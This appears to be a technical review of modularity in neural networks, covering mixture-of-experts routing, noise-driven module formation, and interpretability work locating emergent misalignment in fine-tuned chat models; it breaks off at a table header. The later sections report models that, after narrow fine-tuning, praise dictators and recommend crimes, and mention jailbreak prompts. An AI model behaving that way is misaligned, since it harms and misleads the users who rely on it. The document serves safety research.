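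For a token with residual stream $x$, the router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert. It converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1, and selects the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Only these experts run. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the layer's output as

$$\text{out}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_j E_j^{\text{shared}}(x),$$

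where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The second sum is for shared experts, which some models run on every token.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The model runs the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. Some models, including Mixtral, calculate the probabilities from the selected scores alone, which here would give 0.73 and 0.27. The model repeats these steps for the next token and in the next layer, which has its own experts.

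Training adjusts the router through the factors $p_i$. If more of an expert's output would have lowered the loss, gradient descent raises its score for similar tokens. Experts that the router didn't select learn nothing from that token, so the model can collapse onto a few experts in the same way as competing modules can. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss,

$$n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,P_i,$$

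where $n$ is the number of experts that the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is its average probability. With four experts and $k = 1$, perfectly even use gives $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 1$. Sending every token to one expert with near certainty gives 4.

### What experts specialise in

According to Wang and colleagues, experts in standard models mostly specialise in surface features of the text, such as prepositions or punctuation, rather than in subjects such as chemistry or law. The developers of Mixtral, a model with 32 layers and eight experts in each, similarly reported that routing followed syntax more than subject, with a mild exception for a collection of mathematics problems. A page about chemistry contains the usual prepositions and commas, so processing the whole page uses most or all of the experts.

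The load-balancing loss can strengthen this tendency. Developers often calculate it over only a few documents at a time because that requires less communication between processors. If those documents are all about chemistry, the loss is lowest when their tokens are spread over all the experts, so reserving some experts for chemistry would raise it.

Harmful requests could still have their own experts even if broad subjects don't. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten benign prompts with ten harmful ones across Mixtral's 256 layer-expert pairs. It scored each pair by the expert's share of the selections in that layer and by the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the expert's router weights, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the routing.

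| Result | Selection score | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with similar scores for both groups of prompts | 216 | 245 |
| Experts that scored higher for benign prompts | 22 | 6 |
| Experts that scored higher for harmful prompts | 18 | 5 |
| Experts needed for 80% of the total score, average benign prompt | 151 | 52 |
| Experts needed for 80% of the total score, average harmful prompt | 154 | 58 |
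| Layers where the scores were most concentrated | 8 to 15 | Final layers |

Harmful and benign prompts produced measurable differences, but no small set of experts handled the harmful ones. By either score, an average harmful prompt depended on slightly more experts than an average benign one. Selection was most uneven in layers 8 to 15, while the gradient score rose sharply in the last few layers. The two groups of prompts shared eight of their top ten experts by gradient score, so the experts whose routing mattered most were largely general ones. By selection score, the two groups shared only three of their top ten.

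Siddiky's study is too small to show much about the 18 or 5 experts that scored higher for harmful prompts. He chose the thresholds for a difference after looking at the scores, and used a different one for each score, so the two columns of counts aren't directly comparable. Any two sets of ten prompts will also differ in vocabulary and subject. Comparing two random halves of the benign prompts would show how many differences to expect when harmfulness doesn't vary. The finding that most routing is shared is more secure, and it matches what Mixtral's developers found across subjects.

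### Pretraining experts that can be dropped

Standard experts can't be separated by subject after training, but changing the router during pretraining makes this easier. Earlier methods divided the training text into named subjects and trained separate experts on each. Wang and colleagues object that such labels are hard to obtain, are often ambiguous, and fix the divisions in advance. Their model, also called EMO, uses only document boundaries, assuming that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject.

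For each document, the router first averages its probabilities over all the tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, and the router then selects every token's experts from that pool, even for the commas and prepositions in a document about chemistry. An expert that served only prepositions would be unavailable to any document whose pool left it out, so each pool has to cover grammar as well as the document's subject.

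Two further changes were important. The load-balancing loss covers many more documents at once, so it encourages different documents to use different experts instead of spreading each document over all of them. The size of the pool varies at random from document to document, because a model trained with a fixed pool size worked well only with exactly that number of experts.

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on a trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for any token, and 128 experts per layer, one of which is shared. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, the researchers ranked the experts by average router probability on a few examples and deleted all but the highest-ranked. A single example with its answer was enough to find a suitable set of experts to keep.

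| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The standard model's loss of 15 points removes most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, one of the two collections. With all its experts, it answered 42.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and guessing would score 25 per cent because each question has four options. Fine-tuning the reduced models on the subject did not change this pattern. Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, an earlier method with the same aim, and found it no better than a standard model. Its performance degraded sharply once fewer than 40 per cent of the experts remained.

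With all experts available, EMO performed slightly worse than the standard model overall. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests. Its groups of experts corresponded to subjects such as mathematics and code.

Like Shi and colleagues' tests of sub-networks, these tests show that a small group of experts is sufficient for its subject, but not that deleting the group would remove only that subject. The remaining experts may hold a second copy of the knowledge, and the deleted ones may also be used for other subjects. Overlap is likely in EMO. During training, a pool contains between 8 and all 127 of the experts that the router can choose from. Every size is equally likely, so the average is about 68, and two pools of that size must share at least nine experts. The attention heads and the shared expert process every document, so deleting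 a pool leaves in place whatever they have learned about its subject.

Unlike methods that assign data to modules by label, EMO doesn't let developers choose which experts will store a dangerous subject. If the subject makes up a tiny part of the training text, or appears mostly within documents about ordinary biology or chemistry, the document boundaries do little to make the router separate it from other subjects.

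## Noise and task structure as sources of modules

A network can also become modular without a penalty on connections or a boundary that designers draw in advance. Noise in the units or a penalty on their activity can favour separate channels. Whether the separation helps depends on the inputs, particularly on which values occur together.

### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons fire irregularly, and the variation tends to grow with the firing rate. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether this kind of noise makes artificial networks modular. They took the idea partly from an earlier study in which simulated logic circuits evolved towards modular designs when they had to compute reliably despite random bit flips.

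Their main network is an MLP with three hidden layers of 32 units. It receives four numbers, each drawn independently from between −2 and 2, and has to output $f_1(x_1)$, $f_2(x_2)$, $f_3(x_3)$ and $f_4(x_4)$, where each $f$ is a different random curve. Four separate channels would solve the task, but the early layers can also mix the inputs in almost any way as long as the later layers undo the mixing. Far more solutions mix the inputs than keep them separate.

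During training, each hidden unit with activity $h$ receives random noise whose variance is

$$\sigma^2\,|h|^{\alpha}.$$

Qian and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.1 and varied $\alpha$. A unit with an activity of 4 gets noise with a typical size of 0.1 when $\alpha = 0$, 0.2 when $\alpha = 1$ (Poisson noise) and 0.4 when $\alpha = 2$ (multiplicative noise). The connections formed four modules with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, but stayed mixed with $\alpha = 0$ and without noise. A linear network, in which units pass on their summed input unchanged, was trained to copy the four inputs and did not become modular even with $\alpha = 2$.

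### Counting modules with the graph Laplacian

To count the modules in a layer, Qian and colleagues compare its units by their incoming weights. They take the absolute weights and scale each unit's list to length 1. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of two units is then 1 if they read the same inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no inputs in common. With $d_i$ as the sum of unit $i$'s similarities, including its similarity to itself, the graph Laplacian is the matrix

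$$L_{ij} = \delta_{ij} - \frac{S_{ij}}{d_i},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

As in spectral clustering, we give every unit a number $v_i$. Multiplying by $L$ subtracts the average over similar units from each number. If the groups share no inputs, the result is zero everywhere when all the units within each group have the same number. We can choose that number separately for each group, so $L$ has one independent eigenvector with eigenvalue zero for each group.

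If two units read only $x_1$ and two read only $x_2$, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If all four read both inputs equally, they are 0, 1, 1 and 1. In a real network the groups overlap a little, so some eigenvalues are near zero rather than exactly zero, and Qian and colleagues look for the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. For the task with four functions, a modular layer should have that gap after the fourth eigenvalue.

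This is a measure of wiring, and Qian and colleagues did not check it by ablation. However, function is easier to infer from wiring in this task than it was with Béna and Goodman's digits. A channel that runs from one input to one output and stays separate in every layer between can serve only one of the four functions.

### Why this noise penalises mixing

For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra error from the noise is

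$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \Big(\sum_k w_{kj}^2\Big)\,|h_j|^{\alpha},$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$. Noise therefore does most harm in units that are both very active and strongly connected to the next layer. With $\alpha = 0$ the activity drops out, and what remains is an ordinary L2 penalty on the outgoing weights.

A small linear example shows why the exponent matters. A network has to pass on two quantities, $a$ and $b$. It can give each its own unit, or use one unit for $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and another for $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The sum of the squared weights is the same either way. The table gives the extra error in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

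| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | $2$ | $2$ |
| $\alpha = 1$ | $\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert$ | $\sqrt2 \times$ the larger of $\lvert a\rvert$ and $\lvert b\rvert$ |
| $\alpha = 2$ | $a^2 + b^2$ | $a^2 + b^2$ |

Multiplicative noise favours neither separate nor mixed units in a linear network, which agrees with the linear control. Poisson noise favours separate units when only one quantity is active at a time (1 against 1.41 for $a = 1$ and $b = 0$) and mixed units when both are equally large. Consistent with the first case, Qian and colleagues found that a linear network with Poisson noise became modular when only one input was nonzero in each example.

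They have no exact formula for nonlinear networks, but suspect that the activation function's nonlinearity and the biases are both essential. They also explain the problem with mixing as a failure of cancellation. In a mixed network, the first output is $f_1(x_1)$ plus contributions from the other three inputs that add up to zero. Noise in the units disrupts this cancellation, so some of those contributions remain in the output.

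The noise is not necessary for modules to form. Qian and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on each unit's squared activity multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, and the four modules appeared again. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules but left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because it is close to zero for a unit with almost no outgoing weight. An L2 penalty produced no modules. Tanh and sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, became less modular than ReLU-type units under the combined penalty.

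Dropout acts like this kind of noise. Setting an activity $h$ to zero with probability $p$ gives a mean squared error of $ph^2$, which grows with activity as it does under multiplicative noise. Networks trained with 5 per cent dropout also became modular. This may explain why dropout lowered the normalised cut in the image networks of Filan and colleagues, who had no explanation for it. However, those networks had no list of independent functions to separate, and their clusters were much weaker.

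When the task required mixing, the penalty confined the mixing to one layer. In one version of the task, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the curves. It did so in the first layer, which had three modules, while the later layers had four. In another version, the network had to combine the outputs of two curves, and every layer before the last had four modules. The method can therefore find a separation that isn't present in the raw inputs, at least when a single linear step reveals it.

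In a small network, stronger noise made the connections more modular but raised the error on tests without noise. The amount of data needed is a more serious obstacle. To learn that $x_2$ has no effect on the first output, a network needs examples that lie close together and differ in $x_2$. If "close" means within a tenth of the range on every input, the examples must fill $10^4$ small regions for four inputs and $10^8$ for eight. In the experiments, the number of examples needed before modules appeared did grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A network with the right division built in could treat each function as a separate small problem.

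### Robustness and new combinations

Qian and colleagues added multiplicative noise, at test time only, to networks trained with the combined penalty and to networks trained with L2. With enough training data, the combined-penalty networks made smaller errors, and this advantage appeared at about the same amount of data as the modules. That match suggests that modules contribute to the robustness, but the comparison does not show how much. The penalty is derived from the damage this kind of noise does, so it could also make a network robust without modules, for example by keeping activities low.

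The result on new combinations comes from networks with modules built in, not from networks that noise had made modular. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign, and were then tested on inputs with opposite signs. Modular networks, which processed each input separately before combining them, were almost as accurate on the new combinations as on the old ones, while fully connected networks did much worse. The exceptions were two or three of every 20 modular networks, which learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well but was wrong elsewhere.

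A further experiment tested whether separate blocks compute their functions themselves or just pass their inputs to the fully connected layers that follow. When the blocks were one layer deep, the later layers did part of the computation. Blocks with two or more layers mostly computed the whole of their functions, however many fully connected layers followed.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, study mathematically when built-in modules specialise. They define systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new situations by combining aspects of past experience, for a minimal family of datasets and follow how linear modules learn each component of the task. They work out what modules need to specialise and stress that specialisation is difficult. They also argue that systematic generalisation requires a modular architecture, which fits the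 failure of the fully connected network on the bell-shaped function.

### Which combinations of inputs occur

Data can favour units that mix variables even when the variables are conceptually distinct. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derive when this happens in a simple network with a penalty on activity. The network must represent several variables in units whose activity is never negative, and a linear readout must recover the variables exactly. Among the solutions, they look for the one that minimises the sum of mean squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. A solution is modular if each unit depends on only one variable.

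Since activity cannot be negative, a unit that carries a variable with negative values has to add a bias, and a larger bias means more activity. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can each be −1, 0 or 1. A unit for either variable alone needs a bias of 1. A shared unit for $x + y$ needs a bias large enough to offset the lowest sum that occurs. That bias is 2 if all nine combinations are equally common, but only 1 if the four corners, where both variables are at an extreme, never occur.

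| Combinations in the data | Squared biases, two separate units | Squared bias, shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ | $2^2 = 4$ |
| All except the four corners | $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ | $1^2 = 1$ |

The rest of the mean squared activity is the same for both options, because $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated in both datasets. Separate units therefore have lower mean squared activity in the first case, and the shared unit has lower mean squared activity in the second. One shared unit can't recover both variables. A complete mixed code would use units for $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, as in the noise example, and their squared biases also sum to 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

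If the variables vary continuously between −1 and 1 and the corners are cut off equally, so that the sum never falls below $-c$, a shared unit needs a bias of $c$. It is more efficient than separate units when $c^2 < 2$ ($c$ below about 1.41). Separate units therefore remain more efficient when the gaps at the corners are small.

The general condition also takes correlation into account. For two variables with mean zero, and with signs chosen so that each minimum is no further from zero than the maximum, the best code is modular if and only if

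$$\big(\min\,[w_1x + w_2y]\big)^2 + 2w_1w_2\,\langle xy\rangle \;>\; (w_1 \min x)^2 + (w_2 \min y)^2$$

for every pair of nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $\langle xy\rangle$ is the average product. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in it. The condition always holds if all four corners occur, even when the variables are correlated. In a test of the theory, removing a single example from a dataset was enough to turn a modular solution into a mixed one.

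This suggests why Qian and colleagues needed both biases and nonlinear units. Multiplicative noise also penalises squared activity, so a mixed unit that needs a larger bias harms performance more. Their four inputs were independent, so extreme values of different inputs could occur together, which favours separate units. But in the test on new combinations, the training examples had two corners missing. An activity penalty would probably have favoured mixed units there, so the separation had to come from the design.

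Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. One network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Different hidden units encoded the two answers when the network had ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Removing combinations of region and position at the corners caused mixing, while removing those on the diagonal or adding correlations that left the corners in place caused much less.

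This appears to conflict with Béna and Goodman, who found that specialisation disappeared as the two digits matched more often. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, because Dorrell and colleagues correct for correlation by measuring what a unit reveals about one variable with the others held fixed.

They also point out that this correction works only for variables the experimenter includes in the analysis. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed one object. When the analysis included only two of the objects, the units for the third looked mixed. A unit that looks mixed in a trained network can therefore encode a single variable that nobody thought to measure.

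The theory requires the network to recover every variable exactly, so even a very rare combination of values can determine whether modules form. This limitation matters outside small networks. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable combinations.

### Many tasks and too few units

The number of tasks can also affect modularity. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks on up to 20 tasks that Yang and colleagues had used to find specialised groups of units. The modularity score Q of the recurrent weights had no apparent relation to the number of tasks in networks with 64 or 32 units, but it was higher with more tasks in networks with 25 or 16 units. These smaller networks also had difficulty learning all the tasks, so Wu and Gu attribute the modules to limited capacity.

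They also compared networks that grow with networks that have all their connections from the start. A growing network began with 84 units and no connections, and gained 10 connections every 500 batches until it had 800, the number the fixed networks had throughout. The growing networks became more modular whether new connections favoured nearby units, were random or followed a mixture of the two rules. Both kinds of network ended with the same number of connections, so final sparsity alone can't explain the difference, but the growing networks were much sparser for most of their training.

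*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* extends this comparison to the order of the tasks. Networks that learned several tasks together were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that learned the tasks incrementally were the most modular, and they performed better, even after some of their connections were removed. Their clustering and connection lengths were also closer to those of real brains than were those of networks shaped only by spatial constraints.

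This is weaker evidence for containment than the noise experiments. Q describes the wiring, and Wu and Gu did not test whether disabling a group would remove one task and spare the others. Many of the tasks also share computations, and Saha and colleagues could not separate two tasks of that kind. A small network may have a high Q because its groups are sub-routines that several tasks reuse. Wu and Gu suggest that modules help by letting a network reuse its limited circuits.

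### Pressures in the training of language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that brains must save energy, and that giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to keep activity sparse. Artificial networks have no such metabolic constraint. The rest of this comparison is inference from how developers usually train language models, because the experiments on noise, penalties on activity and task load used much smaller networks.

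Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, which is essentially an L2 penalty. Weight decay alone should do little to separate variables, since it corresponds to noise with $\alpha = 0$ and only the activity cost drives separation in Dorrell and colleagues' theory. The standard loss has no activity term. The residual stream can also hold negative numbers, so a direction there that mixes two variables doesn't need a larger bias.

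Dropout would supply the right kind of noise, and some earlier language models used it, but many recent ones train without it. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic also grow with the size of the number, but they are normally well under 1 per cent of an activity, whereas Qian and colleagues used 10 per cent noise.

The training text is more favourable in some respects. It contains many tasks, and properties such as subject and tone occur in most combinations. It is less clear whether the rare combinations occur often enough to matter, or whether the tasks exceed the capacity of a model with billions of weights. Pretraining also resembles simultaneous rather than incremental learning, because developers shuffle the text and all the connections are present from the start. Fine-tuning comes later, but it normally changes existing weights rather than adding connections.

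Developers could add dropout or the weighted penalty on activity to pretraining, but neither specifies which distinctions matter for safety. If the amount of data needed also grows exponentially in language models, the separation might never emerge for a subject that appears in only a small part of the training text.

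## Finding emergent misalignment inside a finished model

The modules discussed so far came from pressures or designs that act during training. But developers may notice misbehaviour only after training, in a model that wasn't designed to keep it separate. They then have to search the network for a part that produces it. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case for this search because researchers can create it easily and compare the misaligned model with the original.

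Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what it implies about its author's intentions seems to matter.

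### Test models

Many later experiments use three datasets from Turner and colleagues, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Researchers train models on these datasets to study emergent misalignment, so they call them "model organisms". They ask each model questions on other subjects, and a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misalignment.

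The percentage of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Research groups also use different judges and thresholds, so percentages are hard to compare across experiments.

### Attention heads shared by three models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on each of Turner's three datasets. Each misaligned model is the original plus a low-rank adapter, so deleting the adapter would repair the model without any search for the parts responsible. The question is whether the misbehaviour the adapter causes passes through a small part of the network.

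They first estimated a misalignment direction for each model. For each of 50 prompts they had one misaligned and one aligned answer. They ran the fine-tuned model on both, averaged the residual stream at layer $l$ over the tokens of each answer, and took the mean difference:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar h_{i,l}^{\,\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{i,l}^{\,\text{aligned}}\right).$$

This direction may also reflect differences in content or style, so they used it only to rank heads. They chose layer 23 of 36, where fine-tuning had moved activity far towards the direction in all three models.

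To rank the heads, they moved them one at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original. Both models received the same prompt, and the output of head $H$ in the fine-tuned model replaced its output in the original. The rest of the original model then ran as usual. The head's score is

$$R(H) = \cos\left(h^{\text{with } H \text{ replaced}},\, v\right) - \cos\left(h^{\text{original}},\, v\right),$$

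averaged over the 50 prompts, where $h$ is the residual stream at layer 23 on the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means that the head alone moves the original model's activity towards misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir scored all 16 heads in each of the 23 earlier layers, 368 heads per model.

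Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. Three lists of five heads drawn at random would share about 0.001 heads on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence. But the models started from the same weights and all learned to give advice, so the overlap may just reflect heads that change a lot under any fine-tuning of that kind. Applying the same ranking to a model fine-tuned on good advice would help test this.

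The main experiment reversed the replacement. While a misaligned model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those the heads would have had in the original model. As a control, they did the same for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads restored | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
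| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Relative fall with top five restored | 41% | 75% | 73% |

In the finance and sports models, the top five heads eliminated about three quarters of the misaligned answers, while random heads had no benefit. The medical result is much weaker, because random heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5.4 points, a third of the 16 points that the top five achieved. The medical effect was also weaker in the earlier ranking, where moving the top five heads into the original model reproduced only about a fifth of the full shift towards the misalignment direction, compared with about half for finance and sports.

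All these rates come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so these 144 answers provide much less information than answers to 144 different prompts would. The 95 per cent interval for the fall in the medical model's rate is 6 to 27 percentage points. The nine prompts also provoked misalignment unusually often. On a wider set of 168 prompts, the three models gave misaligned answers between 27 and 35 per cent of the time.

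Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads do the same thing in each model. They transferred the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another and measured the relative probability of fixed misaligned and aligned answers. The transferred outputs had on average between 0.59 and 1.19 times the effect of the receiving model's own outputs. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable by this measure, which differs from the rate of misaligned answers in free text.

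### Removing a direction

Misalignment may also sit in a direction of activity that many heads and MLP layers contribute to. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, looked for one in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on bad medical advice without an adapter. Like several earlier groups, they call it a persona direction, on the theory that fine-tuning brings out a harmful character that the model could already represent. They estimated it from the difference between mean activity on misaligned and aligned responses, and removed it by subtracting the activity's component along it:

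$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot \hat p)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Doing this in the group of layers where it worked best lowered misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, and removing a random direction left them near 22 per cent. Doing it in every layer lowered them to 3.1 per cent but also made the answers less coherent. Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, including incoherent ones, so part of that further fall may come from answers that were too garbled to count as misaligned.

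The direction has to come from the same model it is removed from. When Drake and Eberstadt took it from a model trained on insecure code, the medical model stayed misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a medical version of Olmo, another open model. Removing that model's own direction lowered its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing a direction taken from an insecure-code version of Olmo raised them to 15.3 per cent.

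Haseeb and Tahir found shared heads across three datasets, but all three consist of advice to a user, so the heads may recur because the data have the same form. Li and colleagues found that the medical and financial directions in Olmo were similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions were almost perpendicular. Insecure code would therefore be a better test of whether different kinds of misalignment share heads.

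### Being misaligned and depicting a bad character

Nadaf looked for the persona in a model that nobody had made misaligned. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activity therefore reflects the description of the speaker and not the content of the response. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences with a subspace of four directions. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces score 0.0008.

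Adding this subspace to the original model's activity made up to 45 per cent of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Removing it from a fine-tuned model during generation eliminated 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent interval, 17 to 52). Fine-tuning therefore seems to use something the model already had. This makes containment harder, because the original model may need the same directions for harmless purposes, such as writing a villain's lines.

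Nadaf then tested whether a model's tendency to be misaligned can be separated from its ability to depict a bad character. Nadaf derived the direction for being misaligned from responses that the model read after a description of either a misaligned or an aligned assistant. For the depicting direction, the assistant stayed helpful throughout but quoted either a villain or a neutral character. Subtracting the overlap with the depicting direction left about 99 per cent of the misalignment direction at each of three layers, so the two looked almost completely separate by geometry alone.

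Removing the remaining direction from the model's weights should then have reduced the tendency to misbehave and spared the ability to depict villains. Nadaf measured both by the relative probability of fixed pieces of text. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, and the preference for text in a bad character's voice fell by 0.46. The difference could be due to chance, but a defence would need the preference for misaligned answers to fall more. Removing the main direction for depicting villains was more selective, lowering the preference for text in a bad character's voice by 0.80 and the preference for misaligned answers by only 0.05. This is only half of a double dissociation, because removing the other direction did not selectively reduce the tendency to misbehave.

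The test is weak in several ways. It uses the original model, which was not misaligned, and it measures probabilities instead of generated answers. The two measures use 75 and 24 distinct items, so Nadaf can't rule out a modest protective effect.

### Why separate directions may not be separate parts

Almost any two directions in a large network are nearly at right angles. In the 5,120 dimensions of Nadaf's model, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.014. Finding that 99 per cent of one direction lies outside another is therefore expected if the two are unrelated, and it does not show how later layers use them.

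A later layer can depend on both. Let $s$ be the activity along the direction for being misaligned and $d$ the activity along the direction for depicting a bad character, and suppose that a later unit, which the model needs for any harmful text, computes

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; s + d - 1).$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Text | $s$ | $d$ | Output | Output without $s$ | Output without $d$ |
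|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own misaligned answer | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A villain's lines in a story | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two directions are perpendicular, but removing $s$ stops both kinds of text because the unit needs some of $s$ for each. Removing $d$ stops the villain text and leaves the misaligned answer mostly intact, which resembles Nadaf's lopsided result. Removing a perfectly distinct direction can also leave the behaviour in place, if later layers can get the same information from elsewhere. Only disabling the part and measuring both abilities can distinguish these cases.

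### Paths through many layers

In *TraceRouter++*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful content seldom sits in isolated neurons and instead travels along routes through many layers. If so, blocking one point leaves other routes open. It also disrupts harmless computations that share the blocked neurons. Their method starts at the earliest layer where attention clearly differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and breaks that layer's activity into simpler features. They then switch features off to see which later activity depends on them. Finally, they shift activity along the resulting route towards the values typical of safe prompts, which should do less damage than setting it to zero.

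They developed this view for harmful requests and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, not for emergent misalignment. The view would explain why restoring five heads or removing one direction leaves some misalignment. It also fits Siddiky's finding that harmful and benign prompts use mostly the same experts in Mixtral.

Some misalignment would also remain if the part responsible were compact but somewhat larger than five heads. All of Haseeb and Tahir's top heads lie in layers 17 to 22, and the sixth to twentieth heads on each list might account for much of what remained. Restoring more heads in order of rank would help to test this. If the misbehaviour is compact, it should almost vanish after a few more heads, whereas if it is spread out, it should fall slowly, probably along with other abilities. Even if it did almost vanish, the restored heads may only pass on a change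 that the adapter made in earlier layers, because a head's output depends on all the layers before it.

### How stable the phenomenon is

Anyone searching for the part of a model that produces emergent misalignment assumes that there is one phenomenon to find. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment appeared as expected after the first risky phase, but just 40 safe examples removed most of it. The model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

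The apparent immunity turned out to be due to length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the later phase. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier reports suggest. Nadaf objects that the mismatch was in the safe answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, and that correcting it removed the apparent immunity, not the misalignment. This objection seems right, since the experiment reproduces emergent misalignment and mainly discredits a claim about recovery from it.

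Rao and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model that would mark the onset of misalignment. The adapter's weights changed direction sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. This is evidence against one proposed signal of onset, but it has little bearing on where in the network the misalignment is located.

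Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the details of the data matter. They rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as answers to users who ask for help. Changing a dataset's format but not its content reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. They also used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training example. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

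They regard this as evidence against a general evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to how harmful the answers were. But a shared direction could produce the same correlation if fine-tuning activated it strongly for prompts like the training data and weakly for others. That account is harder to reconcile with the finding that removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse.

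The fine-tuning method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on insecure code and got misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time with a low-rank adapter, but only 0.3 per cent when they changed all the weights. When they changed all the weights using bad medical advice, the rate was about 22 per cent. Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version, so the original difference between the two did not replicate there. Emergent misalignment occurs in many models, but a part found in one of them may be specific to that combination of data, format and method.

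### Results on the four tests

The table compares the three attempts to disable misalignment in a fine-tuned model as it generates answers.

| Test | Top five heads restored | Persona direction removed | Persona subspace removed |
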